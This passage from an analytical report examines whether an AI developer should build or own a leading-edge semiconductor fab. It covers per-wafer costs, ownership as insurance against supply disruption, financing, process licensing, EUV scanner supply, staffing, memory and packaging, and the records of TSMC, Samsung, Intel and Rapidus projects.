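where *u* is the share of capacity in use. A $30 billion module that can process 240,000 wafers a year, written off over five years, has $6 billion of depreciation a year. That is $25,000 per wafer when the fab is full and $50,000 when it is half full.

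The owner must also pay for staff, materials, power and maintenance. In its 2025 accounts, TSMC reported NT$1,528 billion in cost of revenue and NT$680 billion in depreciation. The difference is about $27 billion, or $1,800 per wafer. That average includes many wafers made with older, simpler processes, while a leading-edge wafer goes through far more steps. TSMC's first Arizona module employs about 3,000 people. If each cost $150,000 a year, staff alone would add $1,900 per wafer. A reasonable guess for all operating costs at a leading-edge module running at full capacity is $6,000 per wafer. If half of that is fixed, operating costs rise to $9,000 per wafer when the fab runs at half capacity.

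These assumptions give a total cost of $31,000 per wafer at full output and $59,000 at half output. TSMC does not publish its prices, but trade reports commonly put them at about $20,000 for a 3-nanometre wafer and $30,000 for a 2-nanometre one. A fab running at full output could roughly match TSMC's 2-nanometre price. If its process were only as good as TSMC's 3-nanometre one, its wafers would cost about 50% more than TSMC's.

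Yield matters as much as utilisation. The table uses the yields calculated earlier for an 825 mm² die, which were 43 usable dies per wafer at an experienced fab and 25 at one with twice the defects.

| Case | Cost per wafer | Usable dies | Cost per die |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought from TSMC at $30,000 | $30,000 | 43 | $700 |
| Owned, full, five-year life | $31,000 | 43 | $720 |
| Owned, half full, five-year life | $59,000 | 43 | $1,370 |
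| Owned, full, five-year life, twice the defects | $31,000 | 25 | $1,240 |
| Owned, half full, five-year life, twice the defects | $59,000 | 25 | $2,360 |
| Owned, full, ten-year life | $18,500 | 43 | $430 |
| Owned, full, ten-year life, twice the defects | $18,500 | 25 | $740 |

If the fab stays useful for ten years, depreciation falls to $12,500 per wafer, and even an owner with twice the defects almost matches TSMC's price. Foundries gain from their old plants in the same way, but an owner benefits only if it still wants the chips that a ten-year-old fab can make.

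Depreciation also leaves out the return that investors expect. If they want 10 per cent a year, the owner has to recover about $33,000 of capital cost per wafer over five years, rather than $25,000. The total cost per wafer at full output rises to $39,000, or about $910 per die.

**TSMC's own costs.** A fab owner would want to know how far its costs would exceed TSMC's. The change in TSMC's gross margin as a new process grows reveals more about the cost of that process than the average margin does. TSMC earned 3 per cent of its wafer revenue from the 2-nanometre process in the second quarter of 2026 and 8 per cent in the third (TSMC, 2026). Its gross margin fell by 1.3 percentage points between the two quarters, which TSMC attributed mainly to the new process. If the whole decline came from the five-point rise in the 2-nanometre share, the margin on that process would be 1.3/0.05, or 26 points,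 below the margin on everything else. The 2-nanometre margin would then be about 42 per cent, and a wafer that sells for $30,000 would cost about $17,000 to make.

This estimate is rough because the published revenue shares are rounded, which alone could move the 2-nanometre margin by about five points in either direction, and because other costs also changed between the two quarters. But $17,000 is well below the $25,000 of depreciation in the calculation above, so TSMC probably gets more wafers from each dollar of plant than in that calculation. In its Terafab estimate, Bernstein assumed $35 billion for a fab with 50,000 wafer starts per month, which gives depreciation of only $11,700 per wafer. Tom's Hardware considers $35 billion too low, but adding $6,000 of operating cost gives $17,700 per wafer, close to the $17,000 implied by TSMC's margins. A new owner without TSMC's contractors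 and experience would probably pay more than TSMC does.

Even an expensive die adds little to the cost of a data centre. A one-gigawatt data centre needs 1.2 million compute dies. Paying $1,240 per die instead of $700 adds about $650 million, less than 2 per cent of the roughly $40 billion that a gigawatt of Nvidia hardware costs. In the worst case in the table, the extra cost is $2 billion, or 5 per cent. A developer that would otherwise have no chips could easily accept that, but one that can buy enough from TSMC would be wasting the money.

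### Ownership as insurance

An owned fab can therefore be treated as an insurance policy. The premium is the extra yearly cost *C* of owning the fab over buying the same chips. In a year when outside supply fails, the developer avoids a loss *B*, but only if its own plant keeps running, which has a probability *s*. The insurance breaks even when the yearly probability of a failure is

*p* = *C* / (*B* × *s*)

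If owning a plant costs an extra $3 billion a year, and the plant has a 0.5 chance of running through a supply disruption and so avoiding a $50 billion loss, owning it breaks even when the chance of a disruption is 12 per cent a year.

Of these inputs, the extra cost has the best support. A half-full module costs about $7.1 billion a year and makes wafers that TSMC would sell for $3.6 billion, so its owner pays $3.5 billion extra, or $5.4 billion if investors want a 10 per cent return. A full module with twice the defects costs its owner about $3.3 billion extra. In the best case, a full module with TSMC's yield, the extra cost is only about $240 million before any return to investors.

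Any estimate of the avoided loss is a guess. It would be $50 billion if the fab supplied four gigawatts a year and each missing gigawatt cost the developer $12.5 billion in profit. The actual loss depends on how profitable AI services will be in the 2030s and whether competitors lose their chips too. If they do, a developer without chips loses less business to them, but one that still has chips can gain a great deal.

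The chance that the plant keeps running is also a guess, and it has to account for the supply of memory and packaging, since the dies are useless without them. It might be 0.5 in a blockade of Taiwan that leaves South Korean ports open, and 0.1 in a wider war. A fab can also fail in an ordinary year. In 2025, an outage at a gas supplier sent impure gas into TSMC's Arizona fab and ruined wafers worth millions of dollars. Patel and colleagues cite an estimate that the fab's quarterly profit fell from $140 million to $1.4 million.

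| Extra yearly cost | Loss avoided | Chance the plant keeps running | Break-even yearly probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 billion | $50 billion | 0.5 | 12% |
| $5.4 billion | $50 billion | 0.5 | 22% |
| $3 billion | $100 billion | 0.5 | 6% |
| $3 billion | $20 billion | 0.5 | 30% |
| $3 billion | $50 billion | 0.1 | 60% |

A 12 per cent yearly chance of failure means a 47 per cent chance of at least one failure in five years. Most of the Taiwan experts surveyed called an invasion unlikely within five years, so few would put the risk that high. For a developer that fears only a war over Taiwan, owning a fab would pay only if it prevented a much larger loss or cost much less.

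Counting shortages makes the insurance more attractive because they happen more often than an interruption in Taiwan, though each does less damage. To combine several dangers, the developer multiplies *p*, *B* and *s* for each and adds the results. Suppose a severe shortage has a 30 per cent chance each year and would cost $10 billion, and the plant has a 0.8 probability of running through it. Protection against it is then worth $2.4 billion a year. If an interruption in Taiwan has a 3 per cent chance each year, with the loss and survival odds in the first row of the table, protection against that adds $750 million. The total of $3.15 billion just exceeds the $3 billion premium, and most of it comes from the shortage. These probabilities are illustrative, and they must apply to the years after the fab opens, because an owner that starts now pays for several years before it has any protection.

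A stockpile provides some of the same protection for less money. The 4.8 million dies needed for four gigawatts would cost about $3.4 billion at $700 each. If they lost their value over three years and the money could have earned 10 per cent elsewhere, the stockpile would cost roughly $1.5 billion a year. With the same $50 billion loss and 0.5 chance of finishing the accelerators, the break-even probability is 6 per cent, half that of the fab. But the stockpile would run out after a year, and making it would take more than 110,000 wafers, which TSMC cannot spare at present. A stockpile therefore suits a developer that fears an interruption and can buy early, but one that expects years of shortage would do better with a fab.

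### Paying for the plant

TSMC pays for its fabs from its own income. In 2025 its operations brought in about $73 billion in cash, and it spent $41 billion on plant and equipment. At the end of the year it held nearly $90 billion in cash and owed about $33 billion in bonds and loans, so a year of bad sales would not force it to stop building.

Few AI developers are in that position. A lab that needs Nvidia's credit to obtain servers would struggle to borrow for a fab. Google, Amazon and Microsoft have large profits from other businesses, but a fab would compete with their data centres for money. One module costs about as much as the Nvidia hardware for three-quarters of a gigawatt of data-centre capacity. The hardware earns revenue soon after delivery, while the fab takes years to reach full production.

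A developer that borrowed the full $30 billion at 8 per cent would pay $2.4 billion in interest in the first year, or $10,000 per wafer at full output. Lenders would probably want a high rate, because if the developer failed, they would own a fab that had lost its only customer, probably in a year when demand for AI chips was weak. They would therefore judge the loan mainly by the developer's own credit. Borrowing enough to build many modules is unrealistic. Tom's Hardware puts the cost of Terafab's full terawatt plan at more than $4 trillion, about Nvidia's market value when the article appeared.

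Suppose a developer plans to use 240,000 wafers a year, but demand falls and it needs only half of them. If it buys from TSMC without a binding contract, it saves $3.6 billion. If it owns the fab, it saves only about $360 million in materials and other variable costs, and still bears the $6 billion of depreciation. A take-or-pay contract would expose it to a similar loss, but only until the contract ended.

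An owner could try to sell spare wafers, though other companies are reluctant to use a competitor's fab. SpaceX and Tesla plan for Terafab to supply only themselves and xAI, Musk's AI company, according to Shilov (2026), in *Elon Musk confirms discussions with TSMC about Terafab chipmaking collaboration*. These companies make cars, robots and satellites as well as AI models, so Terafab would have more varied demand than an AI lab's fab. But all three depend on related forecasts about AI and on the same investors.

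Making customers co-owners does not solve the cost problem. In 1996, TSMC founded WaferTech, a fab in Washington State, with Altera, Analog Devices and ISSI, three customers that had urged it to add capacity. Almost every cost exceeded the estimate. The fab took four years to run normally, and its profit margin remained 20 to 25 per cent below that of TSMC's Taiwanese fabs on the same products. TSMC's founder, Morris Chang, later called the project a dream that had become a nightmare. WaferTech's co-owners had orders to place and an experienced manufacturer to run the plant, whereas an AI developer with its own fab might lack such a manufacturer.

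### Keeping the option to expand

A developer does not have to commit $30 billion at once. It can buy land and put up the building first, and order most of the machines only if demand still looks strong. Suppose the site and building cost $5 billion, the equipment costs $25 billion, and the finished fab is equally likely to be worth $50 billion or $15 billion. If the developer commits the whole sum now, its expected gain is $2.5 billion. If it puts up the building and then waits, it can equip the fab in the good case, which yields $25 billion after equipment costs, and abandon it in the bad one. The expected gain is then half of that $25 billion, less the $5 billion already spent, or $7.5 billion, so being able to stop is worth $5 billion.

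TSMC also pays for this kind of flexibility. It recently bought a second large plot near its Arizona fabs, partly for more room to adjust its plans. Each module there has its own building and utility plant but shares the site's other infrastructure, so later modules need less groundwork. Even an empty building can be valuable when cleanroom space is scarce, as it was at TSMC in early 2026.

The example leaves out a drawback of waiting. Chipmaking equipment is in short supply, and TSMC plans its purchases with the toolmakers far in advance. A developer that orders machines only after demand is certain will join the back of the queue, and the shortage it wanted to escape may have ended by the time they arrive. It can keep some flexibility by paying deposits on the machines that take longest to deliver and delaying the rest.

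A small first fab could also lose money and still be worthwhile if it teaches the owner how to run a larger one later. But that experience is useful only if the owner has the money when it is ready to expand, and if the two fabs' processes are similar enough for the lessons to carry over.

### Announcing a fab to get a better deal

A company might also announce a fab mainly to improve its position with existing suppliers. The chip analyst Jon Peddie, in *Terafab*, called Musk's project either the boldest attempt at vertical integration in decades or "the most expensive negotiating tactic in history". He expected that in the near term it would mostly give Musk leverage over how TSMC allocates its wafers and help him recruit chip engineers. He argued that the project forces suppliers to take Musk's demand forecasts seriously even if it never produces a wafer.

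In bargaining theory, a buyer's power depends on what it can do if the talks fail. By the cost estimates above, a developer with a new fab would probably pay more per die than TSMC charges, so the threat to build one gives TSMC little reason to lower its prices. The threat might give TSMC a reason to offer more wafers, since a customer that succeeds in making its own chips may never buy from TSMC again.

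Events in the autumn of 2026 partly support this explanation. Musk confirmed in early October that he was talking to TSMC, and TSMC first acknowledged the talks publicly on 15 October (Chen, 2026, *TSMC breaks silence on Musk's Terafab*). Wei said on the earnings call that TSMC was discussing whether it could use capacity at Terafab, and that it had no intention of leaving business to others. In early November, 凤凰网 relayed a supply-chain report that Musk was reconsidering his plan and might give TSMC a larger role. The two sides might discuss control of the fab, joint investment and cooperation on technology, including packaging.

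The timing does not prove that Terafab changed TSMC's behaviour. TSMC already had almost 20 fabs under construction for its other customers, and it was considering a site of its own in Texas. A veteran analyst quoted in Focus Taiwan's *Musk's Terafab plan poses no short-term threat to TSMC* (2026) expected the project to take five to ten years and to have no effect on TSMC in the short or medium term. TSMC could therefore wait to see whether the fab worked before conceding anything. By early November the announcement had led to negotiations, but the parties had not settled the ownership, the investment shares or the division of work, and Musk had not publicly secured any wafers.

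Announcing a fab costs little, so suppliers have reason to doubt an announcement until the company spends money on it. Spending the planned $16.8 billion on Terafab's first phase would make the threat to build far more credible, but by then Musk's companies would bear most of the financial risk of building a fab. Peddie suggests watching equipment purchases, particularly orders to ASML, to judge whether the project is serious. A company that wanted only a better allocation from TSMC could stop before it paid for ASML's scanners.

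## Acquiring the process, the machines and the staff

A company building a fab has to choose a manufacturing process early, because the process determines which machines it must order. It can develop a process, license one, let a foundry run a plant on its site, or buy a chipmaker or fab that already has a process.

### Developing a process

Developing a leading-edge process takes at least five years, according to Tom's Hardware. Engineers first choose a transistor structure and simulate its behavior. They then work out the hundreds of steps that build the transistors, the contacts above them and the wiring connecting them. Each step has settings such as temperature, pressure and gas flow. A setting that produces a perfect layer when tested alone can damage the layer underneath, so engineers have to tune the steps together on real wafers in a development fab.

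The manufacturer also has to write a process design kit, the files that chip designers work from. The kit contains layout rules, models of how the transistors and wires behave, and a library of tested basic circuits. Finally, engineers move the process to a production fab and raise its yield there.

A developer that began now would not have a process before the end of 2031. Even if that process matched today's 2-nanometre ones, it would be behind A14, TSMC's next major process, which is planned for volume production in 2028. There is also no recent precedent for an AI developer starting a foundry alone. Tom's Hardware points out that the foundries founded in recent decades were spun off from established chipmakers, had government backing or served niche markets.

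### What a licence transfers

A company may be able to license more of a process than its transistor design, although Tom's Hardware argues that the design is probably the only part that can be licensed. In 2014, GlobalFoundries dropped its own 14-nanometre process and licensed Samsung's, and about two years later AMD was selling graphics chips that GlobalFoundries had made with it in New York State. But GlobalFoundries already had a working fab and experienced engineers.

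A broad licence can include:

- the transistor design, with its dimensions and materials
- the recipes, meaning the order of the steps and the settings for each machine
- the design kit, so that designers can start work before the fab is finished
- help from engineers, who work at the new fab or train its staff at the old one.

The value of a licence depends on what the licensor knows. IBM licensed its 2-nanometre transistor technology to Rapidus, a Japanese company founded in 2022, and about 150 Rapidus engineers went to work with IBM's researchers in Albany, New York. IBM could teach Rapidus a research process, but it had no experience of making 2-nanometre chips in volume because it had handed its chip plants to GlobalFoundries in 2015.

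Even complete recipes do not give the same yield on a new line. Two machines of the same model differ slightly, as do the water, gases and air in two buildings. These small differences matter because there are so many steps. If each of 1,000 steps has a 99.99 per cent chance of leaving a die unharmed, 90 per cent of dies survive them all. If the chance is 99.9 per cent, only 37 per cent survive. Intel therefore duplicates the machines and settings of the development fab as closely as possible, a method it calls "Copy Exactly". A licensee can do the same only if it can buy the same machines.

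Engineers have to find the remaining defects on the new line by changing a step, waiting for wafers to finish and examining the result. Each wafer takes 14 to 20 weeks, so a fab can complete about three such rounds in a row each year. If the defect density starts at 0.4 per square centimetre and each round removes a quarter of the remaining defects, getting down to 0.1 would take five rounds, or about 20 months. If a good licence lets the fab start at 0.2, it would take three rounds, or about a year. Engineers can run many experiments in parallel and test partly processed wafers, but spending more money does little to make a wafer finish sooner.

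A developer also needs a chipmaker willing to license its process. TSMC has little reason to license its best process to a customer that would then stop buying wafers. Samsung and Intel have fewer outside customers to lose, so they are more plausible licensors.

### Hosting a foundry or buying a plant

A developer can provide a site and money and let a foundry run its own process there. TSMC's plant in Kumamoto, Japan, is close to this arrangement. Sony, its main customer, owns a minority share along with Denso and Toyota, while TSMC holds the majority and operates the plant. Construction began in April 2022, and the first phase reached high-volume production in 2025, according to Patel and colleagues. The plant makes 28 and 16 nanometre chips, which are much easier to make than leading-edge ones. The partners get a nearby source of chips but don't control the plant. TSMC has also demanded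 the right to operate any shared plant at Terafab.

Buying a chipmaker would give an AI developer the process, machines and staff at once. But the only candidates at the leading edge are TSMC, Samsung and Intel, and their home governments would be unlikely to let an AI developer take control.

Companies do sell older fabs, sometimes cheaply. IBM agreed to pay GlobalFoundries $1.5 billion to take over its loss-making chip business, and in 2019 GlobalFoundries agreed to sell one of the former IBM plants to ON Semiconductor for $430 million. The buyer of an older fab gets a building, power, water, permits and trained workers, but still needs a modern process and EUV scanners, which weigh about 180 tonnes each and may not fit in an older cleanroom.

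| Route | Likely time to full production | What the developer controls | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Develop a process | Seven years or more | The whole fab | Expertise |
| License a process | Four to seven years | The whole fab, within the licence terms | A willing licensor and a slow ramp |
| Host a foundry | Three to five years | Its contracted share of output | The foundry's terms |
| Buy a leading-edge chipmaker | None for existing capacity | The whole company | Price and government approval |
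| Buy an older fab and license a process | Perhaps a year less than a new licensed fab | The whole fab, within the licence terms | Fitting new machines into an old building |

The times are rough estimates, based on C.C. Wei's figure of three to five years for a new TSMC fab plus extra time for an inexperienced owner. Licensing a process is the most realistic way to own and control a leading-edge fab, but hosting a foundry would probably produce chips sooner.

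### From site work to full production

Patel and colleagues divide TSMC's construction work into three phases. Contractors first build the foundation, steel frame and walls, then install the cleanroom, electrical systems and pipes, and finally connect the manufacturing machines. TSMC awards each contract separately and coordinates the contractors itself. Other foundries usually hire one company to design and build the whole plant, and a first-time owner would probably have to do the same.

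| Stage | Typical duration |
|---|---|
| Design, permits and site preparation | 6–12 months |
| Foundation and building shell | 12–18 months |
| Cleanroom, power, water and gas systems | 6–12 months, partly alongside the shell |
| Installing and connecting the first set of machines | 6–12 months |
| Test wafers and qualification | 6–12 months, starting before all machines are in |
| Ramp to full output | 12–24 months |

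The ranges are approximate. The stages overlap, so the total time is shorter than the sum of the stages. Permits take about twice as long in the United States as in Taiwan, where some approvals have a time limit.

During qualification, the fab shows that it can make chips that work consistently and last. Engineers run test wafers through the whole process, correct the faults and run more. They then operate finished chips at high temperature, commonly for 1,000 hours (about six weeks), to find those that would fail early. Each customer also has to qualify its own design on the new line. Two runs through the process, at 14 to 20 weeks each, and one high-temperature test alone take 8 to 11 months.

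The work between finishing the building and qualifying the production line appears to fall behind schedule most often. Every machine needs its own power, gas, water and exhaust connections, and must then process wafers to specification before the next machine can use them. In July 2023, TSMC said it had too few skilled workers to install equipment at its first Arizona fab, and it postponed production from 2024 to 2025. Production ultimately began in late 2024.

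TSMC's second Arizona fab also stood without production machines after the company completed the structure in 2025. Chen (2026), in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*, reported that machines would start to arrive only in the fourth quarter of 2026.

TSMC is attempting a faster schedule in Taiwan. It planned to break ground on an A14 fab in Taichung on 5 November 2025, according to AnySilicon's *TSMC to Break Ground on 1.4nm "A14" Fab on November 5* (2025). It plans trial production at the end of 2027 and volume production in 2028, according to TweakTown's *TSMC begins work on 'world's most advanced' chip fab*. Even with its usual contractors and engineers nearby, TSMC allows about two years between groundbreaking and trial production.

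### The machines

Tom's Hardware estimates that a 3-nanometre fab module with 20,000 to 30,000 wafer starts per month needs 80 to 100 scanners. By the same estimate, the module also needs hundreds of machines each for coating and baking, etching, and deposition, and more than 100 for measurement and inspection. Only some of the scanners use EUV light, and the rest use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. The most advanced DUV machines are immersion scanners, which print finer patterns by keeping a film of water between the lens and the wafer.

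ASML shipped 48 EUV scanners and 131 immersion scanners in 2025, up from 44 and 129 in 2024. A module would take about half of a year's shipments if it used only these two types, but the real share is lower because fabs also use simpler DUV scanners, which ASML, Nikon and Canon all make.

If a process uses EUV for 20 layers, a module with 20,000 wafer starts per month needs 400,000 EUV exposures a month. A scanner that averages 2,000 exposures a day, including stoppages, makes 60,000 a month, so the module needs about seven scanners, or 15 per cent of ASML's 2025 shipments. At more than €200 million each, the seven would cost around €1.5 billion. That is a small part of the price of a fab, and getting a place in ASML's order queue may be harder than paying for the scanners.

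ASML said in 2022 that it planned to expand its capacity to 90 standard EUV scanners and 600 DUV scanners a year by 2025 or 2026. It shipped little more than half that many EUV scanners in 2025, partly because orders were weak after chipmakers postponed several fabs. Orders then recovered, and at the end of 2025 ASML had €38.8 billion of unfilled orders, compared with sales of €32.7 billion that year.

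ASML cannot expand faster than its suppliers. Zeiss is the only company that makes the mirrors for EUV scanners, and Trumpf supplies the lasers that help generate the light. Each scanner contains a very large number of other parts, and a shortage of just one can delay the whole machine. A supplier of a unique part may also need custom equipment before it can increase production.

ASML plans production around its customers' forecasts and firm orders, and it takes deposits. It does not publish a formula for dividing scarce scanners among customers. Chipmakers typically order EUV scanners a year or more before delivery, which favours companies such as TSMC that plan many fabs in advance. During the chip shortage of 2021 and 2022, ASML delivered some machines before it had finished testing them, then completed the tests at the customer's fab. A new owner could accept a machine this way only if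 its cleanroom were ready and ASML had engineers to send.

A new owner can do without ASML's newest EUV scanners, called High-NA EUV, which print finer detail and cost much more. According to 张, Wei said in October that TSMC would adopt them in 2030, and TrendForce relays a report that A14 will not use them. But TSMC and the memory makers will also be buying many standard EUV scanners at that time.

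### The staff

At the peak of construction, a leading-edge fab has 4,000 to 7,000 workers on site, according to Tom's Hardware, and 10,000 or more take part over the whole project. Some of the jobs, such as welding gas pipes that must not shed particles, require more than ordinary building experience. TSMC sent about 500 extra workers from Taiwan to finish its first Arizona module.

To run the fab, the owner needs engineers for each type of step and integration engineers who make the steps work together. It also needs yield engineers to trace defects to their source and technicians to keep the machines running. TSMC (2020) expected its first Arizona fab to create more than 1,600 jobs, but it now employs about 3,000 people, according to Tom's Hardware. Some are managers who can also serve later modules, so each additional module may need only about 1,500 people.

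Technicians are the easiest to find, because an owner can train them. TSMC says its technician jobs in Arizona do not require a college degree, and it offers free training. Experienced integration and yield engineers are much scarcer. A new fab may need only a few hundred, but most of those who have brought a recent process to volume production work for TSMC, Samsung or Intel. TSMC has built its workforce over decades and now runs 57 semiconductor programmes with 17 Taiwanese universities. Almost 90 per cent of its employees are Taiwanese, and many would have to move abroad to join an American fab.

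Hiring engineers from a competitor can lead to lawsuits. Liang Mong-song, a senior TSMC researcher, joined Samsung in 2011, and TSMC sued him for passing on its secrets. In 2015 Taiwan's Supreme Court upheld an order that barred him from working for Samsung until the end of that year. A licence that includes help from the licensor's engineers avoids this problem, which is one reason it can be worth more than a licence for the process recipes alone.

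### Adding memory and packaging

A logic fab cannot switch to making HBM when memory is short. HBM is built from DRAM, which stores each bit as charge in a tiny, deep capacitor and so requires a different process and some different machines. The manufacturer also etches holes through each die, fills them with metal, grinds the wafer very thin and bonds 12 or more dies into a stack. If each of 12 bonds has a 98 per cent chance of success, only about 78 per cent of stacks will be bonded successfully.

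Even an experienced memory maker can struggle to make HBM. Samsung announced a 12-layer version of its HBM3E memory in February 2024, but the memory reportedly passed Nvidia's qualification tests only in September 2025. A developer would need a separate licence to make HBM from one of three companies that currently sell all they can produce.

The memory plant would also have to be large. A logic module that supplies 5.7 gigawatts of Blackwell Ultra chips a year, which is UBS's figure, needs 81,000 to 90,000 memory wafers a month. That is over half the capacity of a typical DRAM fab, which Tom's Hardware expects to cost at least $20 billion.

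Logic fabs can make one part of an HBM stack, the base die, which sits beneath the memory and controls it. In the newest stacks, manufacturers increasingly make this die with a logic process. Orders for these dies helped Samsung's foundry business move back towards profit, according to Tom's Hardware's *Samsung's fab roadmaps examined*. A fab owner could offer a memory maker base dies in exchange for part of its HBM, though the memory maker would first have to qualify them.

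Packaging is more realistic for a new entrant. Tom's Hardware puts one phase of an advanced packaging plant at $2 billion to $3.5 billion, about a tenth of the cost of a logic module. Packaging the chips for the same 5.7 gigawatts would take about 13,000 CoWoS wafers a month, or 10 per cent of TSMC's expected capacity at the end of 2026.

TSMC builds its packaging plants separately from its logic fabs. It is building a large packaging base in Chiayi (Qin and Yang, 2026, *TSMC Expands Advanced Packaging Capacity in Southern Taiwan*). In Arizona, it began early work on its first packaging plant only in 2026, although the logic fab there had been in volume production since late 2024. A developer that wanted to produce complete accelerators at its own site would have to start the packaging plant much earlier relative to the fab than TSMC did in Arizona.

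Intel offers an alternative called EMIB, which connects dies through small pieces of silicon embedded in the base of the package instead of one large interposer. Shilov (2026) reported in *Intel 18A yields hit 70% as company signs Microsoft as EMIB customer* that Microsoft became the first company to publicly commit to EMIB.

### How recent projects have gone

| Project | Original plan | Result or current plan |
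|---|---|---|
| TSMC Arizona, first fab | Production in 2024 | Volume production since late 2024 |
| TSMC Arizona, second fab | Production in 2026 | Volume production in the third quarter of 2027 |
| Samsung Taylor, first fab | Operation in the second half of 2024 | Trial run in December 2026, mass production in 2027 |
| Intel 18A | Ready for production in early 2025, later moved up to the second half of 2024 | Volume production in late 2025 |
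| Intel 14A | Trial production in 2027 | Start of high-volume ramp in 2028 |
| Rapidus | Mass production in 2027 | Pilot line started in 2025 |

TSMC's first American plant, WaferTech, began production in 1998, two years after it was founded. TSMC had expected costs similar to Taiwan's and was unprepared for the overruns. Relations between the plant's managers and headquarters became strained, and TSMC sent its head of operations to stabilise the project, which took four years.

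Arizona has gone better, with yields at the first fab that the City of Phoenix describes as comparable to those in Taiwan. TSMC moved a mature process there and brought its own engineers and contractors. TSMC (2022) planned to start production at the second fab in 2026 and later postponed it to 2028. In January 2026 it moved the date up to the second half of 2027 because American customers wanted chips sooner, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Fab 2 in Arizona to begin mass production* (2026).

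The plan has also become more expensive. In 2020, TSMC expected to spend $12 billion on a fab with 20,000 wafer starts per month, or $600,000 per monthly wafer start. In 2022, it budgeted $40 billion for two fabs that would make 600,000 wafers a year, or $800,000 per monthly wafer start. Part of the increase paid for a more advanced process. The total has since grown to $265 billion for 12 fabs and packaging plants, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026).

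**Samsung in Taylor, Texas.** Samsung began building in 2022 with an original budget of $17 billion. Construction stalled in 2024 and 2025, reportedly because Samsung had no committed customers and its planned process had too low a yield. Samsung restarted the project for a 2-nanometre process after Tesla signed a $16.5 billion contract in July 2025, and it held a ceremony for the first equipment in April 2026. The whole campus, with two fabs, a packaging plant and a research centre, may now cost about $44 billion. The first fab should eventually process around 50,000 wafers a month.

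Reports differ on whether production has begun at Samsung's Texas plant. Farooqui (2026), in *Push to make Tesla chips sees Samsung's Texas fab begin production early*, described an early start in September. In November, Free Press Journal's *Samsung's Texas Chip Plant To Begin Trial Operations In December* (2026) relayed a Korean report that a trial run would begin in mid-to-late December. Samsung may have processed some early wafers before the full line was ready. The later report is more consistent with Samsung's plan to ramp up in 2027.

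Yield is still the main doubt about Samsung's 2-nanometre process. Tom's Hardware cites reports of about 55 per cent, below what the company needs to make a profit. Liang (2026) argues in *Samsung's US 2nm ramp faces no room for error* that competitive yields and stable output at Taylor will decide whether Samsung can meet Tesla's delivery schedule and win orders from Broadcom.

**Intel.** Intel developed 18A, its most advanced process in production, for its own processors and for outside customers. It planned to open its new Arizona fab in 2024 but did not declare it fully operational until October 2025. In October 2026, *Intel slashes 18A costs by 40% as foundry posts US$1.9 billion loss* (Hsiao, 2026) described lower manufacturing costs but unfinished work for outside customers. In November 2026, Shilov reported that 18A yields had reached 70 per cent.

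Martin (2026) reported in *Intel's CEO Is 'Disappointed' It Couldn't Meet 'Strong' CPU Demand* that Intel also could not make enough processors to meet demand in the third quarter. A company can therefore have a working process for a year and still lose money and have few wafers to spare. In 2025, Intel warned that it might stop developing its next process, 14A, if it found no large outside customer. By July 2026, it said it was on track to begin ramping up high-volume production in 2028, according to Shilov (2026) in *Intel commits to 14A mass production in 2028*.

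Of these companies, Rapidus most resembles an AI developer with a licence, because it had no earlier fab. It agreed to work with IBM in December 2022, began construction in Hokkaido in September 2023 and started a pilot line in April 2025. Three months later it showed working 2-nanometre transistors. It initially estimated that reaching mass production would cost about ¥5 trillion, much of which the Japanese government is providing. Rapidus planned mass production for 2027, though Tom's Hardware describes that goal as trial production. The transistors show that the licensed design works on the new line, but Rapidus will not know whether the yield is high enough to sell chips at a profit until it produces them in volume.

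The only leading-edge fab in the table that met its original date used a mature process copied from the same company. Established manufacturers missed other dates by about one to three years. A new owner with a licence should allow for a similar delay, which would move full production of a fab begun now from 2029–2031 to 2030–2034.

### How to tell whether a new fab is on course

Groundbreakings and investment totals reveal little. When TSMC broke ground on its fifth Arizona fab on 4 December 2026, President Trump put its investment at $365 billion, and TSMC had to clarify that the figure was still $265 billion, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). The fab has no public production date. Better evidence appears in roughly this order:

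1. **A named process.** The owner has signed a licence or found a foundry to operate the plant, and designers have received a design kit. Without these, it cannot finalise its machine orders or its chips.
2. **Scanner orders and deliveries.** An order to ASML is Peddie's test of whether a project is serious, and a delivery suggests that the cleanroom is ready too.
3. **Specialist hiring.** Samsung is recruiting engineers for etching, metal layers and ion implantation in Texas, along with instructors for new staff. A fab that is still hiring mainly builders is at least a year from volume production.
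4. **A customer's tape-out.** Samsung finished its version of Tesla's AI5 chip for the Taylor fab in July, Nam (2026) reported in *Samsung Taylor fab enters production phase for Tesla's AI5 chip*. The customer has then committed a real design to the process, though samples are still months away.
5. **Yield on a die of known size.** The percentage alone can mislead.
6. **Regular shipments.** Customers sell products that contain chips from the new fab, and output grows from quarter to quarter.

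To compare yields, an outsider can use the simple yield model to estimate the defect density as *D* = −ln(*Y*)/*A*, where *Y* is the share of working dies and *A* is the die area. If Intel's 70 per cent refers to a die of one square centimetre, the density is 0.36 defects per square centimetre, and only 5 per cent of 825 mm² accelerator dies would have no defects. If it refers to a die of four square centimetres, the density is 0.09, and 48 per cent would have none. Intel's figure is therefore consistent with a process that is ready for large accelerators or one that is far from ready.

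Chip shipments also give a rough estimate of how many wafers a fab produces. Apple says TSMC's first Arizona fab is producing more than 100 million chips for it in 2026. If each chip measured 100 mm² and 90 per cent worked, a wafer would yield about 580 working chips, and Apple's order would take about 14,000 wafers a month. That is roughly 70 per cent of the 20,000 a month that TSMC planned in 2020. Many of Apple's chips are probably smaller and would need fewer wafers, but the fab also makes chips for AMD and other customers. This estimate is consistent with Chen's report that the fab is now contributing to TSMC's profits.

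## Where to build and what governments require

A fab's location affects its cost and opening date and determines which governments can help or obstruct the owner. A developer that relies on a foreign chipmaker's process may need permission from that chipmaker's government as well as from the country where it builds.

### The possible sites

Taiwan is the easiest place to run a fab in normal times, but a fab there would not protect a developer from a blockade of the island. Patel and colleagues count 189 semiconductor companies in Hsinchu Science Park alone, and most of TSMC's direct suppliers have factories in Taiwan. TSMC's Cliff Hou says the company can get anything it needs there within an hour. In Arizona, most of TSMC's raw-material suppliers have not yet opened plants.

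South Korea produces most of the world's HBM and has experienced engineers. But its main fabs are within about 120 kilometres of North Korea, and the large chip cluster planned at Yongin needs new power lines that local residents oppose.

Japanese companies make most of the world's photoresist (the light-sensitive coating on wafers) and more than half of its silicon wafers. The Japanese government promised up to ¥476 billion for the first phase of TSMC's Kumamoto plant, about 40 per cent of the cost. Plants in Japan are at risk from earthquakes and within range of Chinese missiles.

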